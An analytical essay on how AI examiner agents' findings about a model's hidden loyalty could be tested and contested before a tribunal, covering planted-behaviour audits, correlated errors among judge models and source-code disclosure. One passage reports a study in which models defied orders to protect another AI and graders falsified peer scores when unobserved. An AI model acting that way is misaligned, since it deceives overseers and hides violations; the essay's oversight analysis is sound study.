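Suppose the loyalty is reported in 41 of 50 runs when the log includes the feature label "interests of State A", and in 12 of 50 when it doesn't. The label's effect is then 58 percentage points, give or take 16, so the finding depends heavily on the part of the report that nobody can verify. If the loyalty were still reported in 36 of 50 runs without the label, the effect would be 10 points, which chance could easily explain.

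When removing the label from the evidence, the developer also has to delete any later mentions of it in the agent's notes, or restart the agent from just before the label appeared. If several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, removing any one of them would change very little, though removing all of them might change a lot.

Swapping evidence is often more informative than removing it. The developer swaps State A and State B throughout the tool results and runs the agent again. An agent that follows the evidence should now report a loyalty to State B, and one that still reports State A is relying on something else. This result is easier to interpret than the one from the noise experiment by Haklay and colleagues, where an unchanged answer could have come from memory or from the real signal that survived. The swap has to be thorough because an article that names State B but quotes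 State A's foreign minister will confuse any reader.

An agent can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. If it always mistakes deference for loyalty, it will report loyalty to State A in every rerun of the original and loyalty to State B when the developer swaps the evidence. To expose that mistake, the developer has to test the agent on a model that defers to officials but has no loyalty.

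### Six questions about State A

The developer's lawyer could turn these methods into questions much like those he would put to a human expert.

| Question | Test that answers it | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target behave as you reported? | Repeat the recorded tool calls and compare results | The full log, the settings and the exact version of the target |
| What did you leave out? | Search every run for fair advice to officials | All runs and transcripts, including those that found nothing |
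| Did your instructions suggest the answer? | Rerun with neutral and opposite instructions | The instructions and a working copy of the agent |
| Which evidence convinced you? | Remove or swap one item and rerun | Saved steps from which the agent can restart |
| Would you have accused an innocent model? | Run the agent on clean models without saying which they are | Suitable models, ideally from a neutral party |
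| What do you mean by "loyalty"? | Have the agent predict the target's answers to new questions | The agent, and questions it hasn't seen |

On the first question, the developer shouldn't expect a repeat test to produce identical figures. If the original test found a slant in 31 percent of 200 answers, a repeat might well find it in 27 percent, because the target's answers vary too. A repeat that found it in only 12 percent would be a serious problem for the regulator.

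The question about omissions is mostly about how many conversations the agent held. The dozen slanted conversations in the report would be 30% of the total if the agent held 40, but only 0.4% if it held 3,000. A regulator that discloses only the run behind its report withholds that total, which is the number the developer needs most.

The questions about instructions and innocent models belong together. Suppose the developer runs the agent 20 times on the disputed model and 20 times on a clean one, under each of three instructions, with these invented results:

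| Instruction to the agent | Reports of loyalty, disputed model | Reports of loyalty, clean model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find evidence that this model favours State A | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.4 |
| Find out whether this model treats officials from different states differently | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 |
| Find evidence that this model treats all officials equally | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 |

A regulator that used only the first instruction could tell the tribunal that 17 of 20 runs had found the loyalty. That is weaker evidence than nine of 20, despite the higher number, because with the first instruction the agent also reports a loyalty in the clean model nearly as often. With so few runs and only one clean model, all three ratios are very uncertain, and a real test would need many more clean models. Even with a test this small, the developer could show that the regulator's high figure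 came largely from its choice of instruction.

For the question about meaning, the lawyer needs cases in which "loyalty" and the innocent explanation, deference to the questioner, predict different answers. For example, an official from State B could ask about a dispute with State A. A target loyal to State A would favour State A, while one that defers to the questioner would favour State B. The agent records its predictions for a hundred such questions before anyone puts them to the target. If the target then favours State B most of the time, the tribunal can reject "loyalty to State A" without asking the agent to defend the phrase.

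### *State v. Pickett* and the right to look inside

All six tests depend on access, which the owner of forensic software may refuse. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby. The DNA on the recovered guns was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so the state turned to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask.

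The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days at a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of its development. The company offered to let the defence inspect the code and take handwritten notes, but not run it, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020). Perlin testified that a person might need hours to decipher a few dozen of the roughly 170,000 lines, the Associated Press (2021) reported. At two hours for 40 lines, reading the whole program would take more than four working years, so handwritten notes would have been of little use.

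The trial judge refused the request, and an appeals court reversed him in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may have the code and the records of testing, bugs and changes, under an order that protects their confidentiality. A judge deciding whether the need exists should consider four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
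- how specific the request is;
- what could protect the company's intellectual property;
- any other relevant facts of the case.

The court reasoned that the law protects trade secrets from theft by competitors and was never meant to hide relevant information from the parties to a criminal case. Without the code, the defence would have to accept the company's word that its program worked, and the judge couldn't make an informed decision about its reliability.

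The court relied on earlier reviews that had found faults. After New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered disclosure of a breathalyser's code, independent experts found significant errors in it. A 2017 review found that a DNA program used in thousands of New York prosecutions was unreliable. The court also mentioned coding errors in STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele, but STRmix (2021) says that the briefs in the case made some incorrect claims about its software. In a later case, *State v. Caneiro*, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey argued that the large volume of tests on samples with known answers was enough to show STRmix's reliability. They complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried the software.

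The prosecutors' argument is stronger for an examiner agent than for DNA software. The code that runs an agent can be short, and the agent's judgement comes from a language model whose weights nobody can read like a program. The developer should still ask for the code, because a mistake in it could mix up the answers to officials and students, or discard the wrong features. But the developer also needs to run the agent, and couldn't carry out most of the six tests if a court ordered disclosure of the code alone. Roth points out that research licences don't require a company to reveal its source code. She adds that some companies offer licences with impossible conditions, such as a veto over publication of the researchers' results.

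*Pickett* wouldn't bind most tribunals that deal with AI rules. A state appeals court decided it in a murder case, with the defendant's liberty at stake, and a company facing a fine has a weaker claim to inspect source code. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the state asked for reconsideration and that other state courts had protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret.

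Confidentiality is also more complicated than it was in *Pickett*, because the agent may run on a model from one of the developer's competitors. The competitor won't want to hand over its weights, and the developer won't want its own model's activations on the competitor's servers. A tribunal could have a neutral laboratory host both models and let each side's outside experts run tests there. The laboratory would have to keep those tests private at first, or the regulator could watch the developer prepare its defence. If the developer relied on a favourable test, it should have to disclose all the similar tests it had run, for the same reason that the regulator has to disclose its failed runs.

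### Who can afford the tests

The instruction test in the table takes 120 runs. Removing five pieces of evidence one at a time takes another 300 runs, 50 for each piece and 50 for comparison. If each run were as short as those in AuditBench, the agent would write about ten million tokens in total, which a large developer could easily afford. At $3,000 per run, the allowance Kirgis and colleagues gave their research agents, the 420 runs would cost about $1.3 million.

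Courts usually worry that the accused can't afford to answer the state's experts. In a case against a large AI company, the regulator may be the poorer party, and the developer could run thousands of variations until one made the agent look unreliable. A small developer, by contrast, could win the right to run the agent but be unable to pay for enough runs to prove anything.

Roth told the US committee that Rule 707 shouldn't raise costs, because judges already have to examine the software behind a human expert's opinion. Stone predicted disclosure disputes on a much larger scale than today's, perhaps over every prompt a party had ever given the system. Roth is right that the rule wouldn't create the expense. But a single examiner agent can produce thousands of transcripts, so Stone's prediction seems realistic for these cases whatever rule applies.

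Timing can matter as much as money. Robert Friedman, a litigator who also wrote to the committee, warned that without a clear duty to disclose early, parties would fight over logs, settings and trade secrets in the last weeks before trial. But Roth asked for some flexibility, since a defendant may not realise before trial that it needs an expert. In an EU case, the developer might have only 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It could complete 420 runs in that time if the log, the agent and the preserved target were available on the first day, but probably not if it had to spend two weeks arguing for access to them.

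## Is it circular to use one AI's evidence about another?

A developer that gets access in time will still need AI for most of its tests. A judge model marks the target's answers as slanted or fair, a language model writes many of the questions, and an agent may search the transcripts. The regulator's case depends on AI in much the same way, so either side could call the other's evidence circular. The word covers four separate worries:

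- self-certification, where the only evidence that an examiner is reliable comes from the examiner itself or from models like it;
- shared error, where the examiner makes the same mistakes as the target, or as the model that checks its work;
- favouritism, where the examiner goes easy on the target or on the company that made it;
- endless checking, where every check relies on something that needs a check of its own.

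Shared blind spots and bias can occur separately. An impartial examiner may have the same blind spots as the target, and one with an excellent record on independent tests may still be lenient towards its maker's models.

### The fuel gauge

Philosophers have long studied self-certification, mostly with human senses in mind. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston considered how a person might prove that her eyesight is reliable. She could list the many times she seemed to see something and it was really there, but she knows it was there only from having looked. The argument is circular because she relies on her eyesight to establish the premises, though not in the ordinary way, since the reliability of her eyesight isn't itself a premise. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify her belief if her eyesight is in fact reliable, but that it couldn't persuade anyone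 who doubted this. A tribunal has to take the doubter's position, because the developer disputes that the examiner is reliable.

Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver trusts her fuel gauge without evidence that it works. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is very reliable. But she has never checked the tank, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record. An examiner agent could build a similar record by reporting loyalties in 50 models, rereading its own logs, and counting 50 correct findings. Having a second copy of the same agent read the logs would help little.

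Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) turns the problem into a dilemma. If the driver can learn from the gauge before she knows it is reliable, she can prove its reliability far too easily. If she has to know it is reliable first, she needs another source of knowledge, which she would also have to know is reliable.

Human experts and ordinary instruments raise the same dilemma, and courts rely on them every day. Nobody expects a radiologist to prove that her eyesight is reliable without relying on anyone's eyesight. A hospital can compare her diagnoses with what surgeons later find, just as a driver can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick. The dipstick can also be wrong, but the faults that make a gauge stick don't make a dipstick come out wet, so the two are unlikely to be wrong together. The dipstick could also have shown that the tank was empty, whereas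 no result of the driver's own procedure could have counted against the gauge.

A planted-behaviour test comes closest to measuring an examiner agent's accuracy directly, because the researchers know what they planted. But they rely heavily on language models to run these tests, so a tribunal would want to know which steps the models carried out.

### Which AI did what

Models from one company, Anthropic, did nearly all the work in AuditBench. To make the demonstrations, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude Sonnet, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, play a model with the hidden behaviour. For the secret loyalty, it showed a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the situations and asked the questions. For the targets trained on documents, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a story about researchers who discover the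 behaviour, and Claude 3.5 Haiku expanded it into the training documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated the targets, and another Claude model graded its answers.

| Role | AuditBench | Circuit study by Haklay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decided the right answer | The researchers | Human researchers in earlier papers |
| Wrote the training texts | Claude models | Nobody, since the targets already existed |
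| Was the target | Llama 3.3 70B, with a second set on Qwen 3 14B | GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models |
| Investigated | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Graded the answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5, except for one score |

The targets trained on Claude-written demonstrations learned Claude's idea of how a disloyal model talks. An examiner that also runs on Claude might detect their loyalties more easily than loyalties that arose in some other way, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. Researchers could test this by having another developer's model write the demonstrations and comparing the results.

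The grading is less circular than it appears. The judge model receives the researchers' own description of the planted behaviour and decides whether one of the agent's predictions matches it, so it needs no other information about what is inside the target. The agent's frequent failures also offer some reassurance, because a judge biased towards other models' answers would probably have given it a higher success rate than 35.5 percent with chat alone.

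A lenient judge could still raise the score somewhat. If s is the true sensitivity and the judge accepts a fraction e of wrong answers, then

measured sensitivity = s + (1 − s)e

With e at 5 percent, a true sensitivity of 18 percent would appear as 22 percent. A tribunal could accept that error. But if the same judge decided whether the agent's reports on clean models were accusations, a 5 percent error would hide any false-positive rate below 5 percent. Limiting the agent to fixed answers and having a simple program count them is better for clean models.

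Haklay and colleagues used judges from outside the examiner's model family. GPT-5 compared Claude's explanations with those of human experts, which reduces the risk that a model approves its own style but doesn't remove shared knowledge, because both models had some memory of one of the published circuits. One of the three scores used no judge. A standard matching algorithm paired the agent's groups of components with the experts' groups to get the largest overlap, then counted the components in matching groups. Anyone can rerun that calculation, but it only tests whether the agent grouped the components correctly. The agent could get full marks with a wrong account of what each group does.

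### Mistakes that models have in common

Two models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

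Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A regulator therefore can't prove that two examiners are independent by showing that different companies sell them.

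Raw agreement can also mislead in the other direction, because two good examiners will usually agree just by being right. A fairer measure of similarity corrects for this:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of cases in which the two AIs are both right or both wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time, the overlap expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, so an observed overlap of 82 percent would show no similarity. An overlap of 94 percent would give a similarity of 0.67. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with about equally capable models from other developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar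 mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on deciding which of two answers is better, which is closer to an examiner's work than answering quiz questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs. Yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. In a wider comparison of six leading models on the first task, models from different companies shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did with one another (0.42 against 0.40).

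Unanimity among such models is weaker evidence than unanimity among independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and on those they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. On 51 items every model was wrong. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carry about as much information as two independent votes. Human annotators scored between four and six on the same measure.

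Some of those items are ambiguous enough that the answers marked wrong may be defensible, so the exact figures call for some caution. But a benchmark on a more settled subject produced a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

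### What a second examiner is worth

Suppose the regulator hires a second examiner, and it also reports a loyalty to State A. How much this adds depends on how often the two would be wrong together. Let each examiner have sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, and let ρ be the correlation between their verdicts, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). Then

P(both report it, if the allegation is true) = s² + ρs(1 − s)

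P(both report it, if the allegation is false) = f² + ρf(1 − f)

The joint likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If each examiner has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, one examiner alone has a likelihood ratio of 12. If the examiners are independent, the joint ratio is 0.36/0.0025, or 144. At a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.504/0.031, or about 16.

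| Correlation between verdicts | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability after both findings, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 94% |
| 0.07 | 65 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 34 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 21 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 64% |
| 1 | 12 | 57% |

A tribunal that treated the examiners as independent would think it 94 percent likely that the model favours State A, when the right figure might be 64 percent. Even a modest correlation matters, because the likelihood ratio falls from 144 to 34 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, and then only to 12 as it rises from 0.2 to 1. The value of 0.6 is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models on a judging task, but two examiner agents' errors on clean models might be more or less correlated than that.

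Correlation between two examiners' verdicts weakens their joint evidence when it occurs on innocent models. If the verdicts had a correlation of 0.6 on innocent models but were independent on guilty ones, the joint ratio would be 0.36/0.031, or 11.6. Two matching accusations would be slightly weaker evidence than one accusation from a single examiner. This could happen if both examiners mistake deference for loyalty but use very different methods to look for real loyalties. If instead the correlation were 0.6 on guilty models and zero on innocent ones, the ratio would rise to about 200. A single measure of the examiners' similarity, taken on a mix of models, would hide this difference.

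A second examiner can be more useful when it disagrees. If one reports the loyalty and the other clears the model, the joint ratio is

s(1 − s) / [f(1 − f)]

or about 5. The correlation drops out as long as it is the same for guilty and innocent models. The probability would then be 36 percent, down from the 57 percent that the first finding had suggested, so the regulator should disclose the second examiner's result along with its failed runs.

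Hiring more examiners soon stops helping when their judgments are correlated. By the same correction that applies to repeated runs of one agent, a panel of n examiners is worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. This can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.6, a panel of any size is worth at most about 1.7 independent examiners. The formula describes how much information a panel holds on average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

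They also found that when a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the panel's average measured correlation may fall while the majority's decisions get worse. A party that wanted a favourable panel could therefore choose examiners with one shared weakness and still report a low average correlation.

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes don't solve the problem of shared mistakes. Kohli tried giving more weight to the accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical errors. Even with access to the right answers, these methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

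### Favouritism, and things that look like it

Earlier researchers had found that judge models rate their own output more highly, so many evaluations use a judge from another model family. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough. Nine judge models marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and a weaker form of the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41.

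A judge model may favor models from its own family only because it makes the same mistakes. Without an answer key, it will accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers wrong when they didn't know them. An old judge model might similarly reject a strong examiner's correct finding because it couldn't follow the evidence.

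If a judge is lenient toward a model because of who made it, the regulator can hide the maker's name, but that doesn't help when the judge and the model share a mistake. In the State A case, an examiner may fail to flag a slanted answer about a border dispute if its own training data contained the same slant, regardless of who made the target.

More worrying evidence came out in April 2026. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz placed models in simulated workplaces where following an order would shut down another AI. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) reports that they tested seven models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that models would defy instructions in order to protect the other AI. In some cases a model had to grade its peers. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a grader might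 pretend to mark accurately when it thought people were watching, then falsify the scores when it thought they weren't. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting anyone. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups this kind of score inflation with earlier cases of models resisting changes to themselves, and notes that it often occurs without any explicit incentive.

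The scenarios were artificial, and a model may have been acting out the kind of story its documents suggested. The motive matters less to a tribunal than the scores. A compliance proceeding has the same structure as the experiment, because the agent grades a model that the regulator may then order off the market. An examiner that behaved this way would miss real violations, so it poses a greater risk to the regulator than to the developer.

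A regulator can test for this at little expense. It gives the agent a set of models with planted loyalties and, in half the runs, warns it in the instructions that a bad report will lead to the model's withdrawal. If the agent finds the loyalty in 60 percent of runs without the warning and 45 percent with it, the warning changes its verdicts. The safest instructions leave out the consequences, although a capable agent might guess them from the case documents.

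### When rivals examine each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their internal tools. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An agent running on a version of Claude Opus 4 held long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own. Claude then summarized and scored each conversation, and the researchers read some of the material. Claude didn't see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model identified itself.

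The results don't suggest strong favouritism. On most of the tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's best public models or better, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. An examiner that strongly favoured its maker's models would have been unlikely to score o3 so well. A smaller bias could still have affected the scores.

The testing conditions were unequal in ways that had nothing to do with the judge. Anthropic had built its software for Claude and made the OpenAI models use tools through plain text, which isn't how OpenAI intends them to work. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6 percent of conversations. But Anthropic had also designed some of its fictional scenarios around faults it already knew about in Claude, which could make Claude look worse. A developer accused on the basis of a rival's audit should ask how the models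 were given tools and how the scenarios were chosen.

The choice of examiner also changed one conclusion. A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, investigated the same six models with shorter conversations and no prepared scenarios. It found o3 no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse. Both agents came from the same company and ran on related models, so a difference in method was enough to change the comparison.

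Bowman and colleagues say they are unsure how many of their findings are real concerns and how many problems they missed. They treat the absolute scores as meaningless because these depend heavily on which 250 opening instructions the agent received. They value such exercises mainly for exposing blind spots in each company's methods, which seems right. The two companies had agreed to cooperate, relaxed some of their safety filters for each other, and exchanged results before publication. In a contested case, a rival would have a commercial reason to find fault, and the developer would have a reason to make the rival's work difficult.

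Neither favouritism nor rivalry would explain a finding that the developer's own examiner makes against the developer. An example would be the developer's internal agent reporting the slant towards State A before the regulator's agent did. Both agents could still be making the same error, however, if they mistake deference for loyalty.

### What each remedy fixes

Six remedies are available, and most of them deal with only some of the worries.

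| Remedy | Self-certification | Shared error | Favouritism | Endless checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner of different lineage | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Audit by a rival developer | Partly | Partly | Replaces it with rivalry | No |
| Hidden controls | Yes, for behaviours like the planted ones | Measures it | Measures it | Ends with whoever made the controls |
| Measurements rerun by ordinary code | Yes, for the figures | Yes, for the figures | Yes, for the figures | Ends with code that people can read |
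| Behavioural confirmation | Yes, if no model has to judge the answers | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Ends with answers that people can read |
| Human check of a random sample | Yes, for the kind of step sampled | Mostly | Mostly | Ends with people |

The obvious choice is an examiner of different lineage, but a different company is a poor guide to lineage. A difference in ability may be a better guide to whether two models make independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. The small judges were independent partly because they made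 many mistakes of their own. A regulator might therefore do better to use a weaker examiner to raise doubts than to give it an equal vote.

Agreement between examiners can also be a reason to investigate further. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes this for panels that check facts without consulting sources. When the judges seem likely to share a blind spot, the system checks the claims they approve against evidence rather than relying on their approval. The equivalent in the State A case would be to rerun the paired questions whenever two related examiners agree that the model is clean.

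Hidden controls are models with known answers that the regulator mixes in with the disputed one. They let the regulator measure the examiners' shared error instead of guessing how correlated their errors are. Two independent examiners, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, would both accuse about one clean model in 400. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would both accuse about three in 100. If they never accuse the same model in a set of 100 clean ones, a correlation that high is hard to believe, because it would produce this result only about 4 percent of the time. However, if a language model wrote the texts used to plant the behaviour, the guilty controls contain only the kinds of disloyalty it generated.

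Rerunning the measurements with ordinary code is easy, but it only checks whether the reported numbers are correct. In the circuit study by Haklay and colleagues, a separate program ran the experiments, so no language model had to report the numbers. A tribunal's own technician could do the same with the feature strengths in the State A report. The result would not depend on who made the target, but it also would not show whether the feature stood for State A's interests or for diplomatic language in general.

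Behavioural confirmation works best when nobody has to judge what counts as slanted. The regulator could ask the target to choose between two bids for a port contract, one from a company in State A and one from a company in State B. It would write 200 pairs of bids and randomly assign the bids in each pair to the two companies. A program can count the choices, so no judge model's errors or preferences can affect the result. A target with no preference would choose State A's company about 100 times, and the chance of it doing so at least 130 times is less than 1 in 10,000. The test supports a narrower claim, however, because a preference in awarding contracts isn't the same as slanted advice about diplomacy.

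When answers can only be marked by judgement, people can check a random sample. If a judge model marked 400 answers, a few people could re-mark 100 of them without seeing the model's marks, the user's job or the agent's label for the feature. If the model's error rate were 5 percent, they would expect to find about five mistakes, and they should check whether most of them favour one side. The mistakes would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but they would matter if all five were fair answers marked as slanted towards State A.

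Better judge models can reduce the number of people needed, but only up to a point. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no statistical correction can cut the amount of trusted data needed by more than half. A regulator examining the most capable model on the market will usually have no judge more capable than that model. Kim and colleagues also advise measuring a judge's errors against known answers separately for each model it judges, so a check made in one case can't simply be reused in the next.

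### Can the circle be broken?

The regulator's best argument is that the charge of circularity would also apply to human experts, who learned from other experts, and to instruments, which people calibrate with other instruments. Courts ask for tests that a method could fail, rather than a foundation that needs no support, and examiner agents have taken such tests and often failed them. The researchers knew the right answers without relying on an AI because they had planted what the agents were looking for. Ordinary code can repeat the measurements, and anyone who reads English can read the target's answers. An agent can also be tested on thousands of hidden controls, far more than any human expert would tolerate, so a laboratory can at least measure its dependence on other models.

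The developer can accept all of that and still object that the independent checks work only for behaviours that somebody planted or that anybody can reproduce. A regulator most needs an examiner when the loyalty is unplanted and nobody can bring it out, and in that case nothing corresponds to the surgeon's findings. A good score on planted loyalties supports the finding only if unplanted ones look similar inside a model, and the main evidence about how they look comes from other AI interpretations. The problem may also get worse. Goel and colleagues point out that as mistakes become harder for people to find, people will leave more of the checking to AI, while the models' mistakes become more alike.

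The regulator has the better argument whenever it can reduce the finding to a count. If the target chooses State A's bid 130 times out of 200, it doesn't matter that an AI suggested the test. Endless checking isn't a serious problem in such cases, because people on either side can do the next check by reading the list of answers.

The developer has the better argument when the only evidence of a loyalty is the agent's reading of some features. A regulator might respond by hiring examiners from five companies, and all five might read the features as allegiance to State A. But if the examiners' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the five are worth about one and a half independent examiners, and none of them has checked the reading against evidence other than the features.
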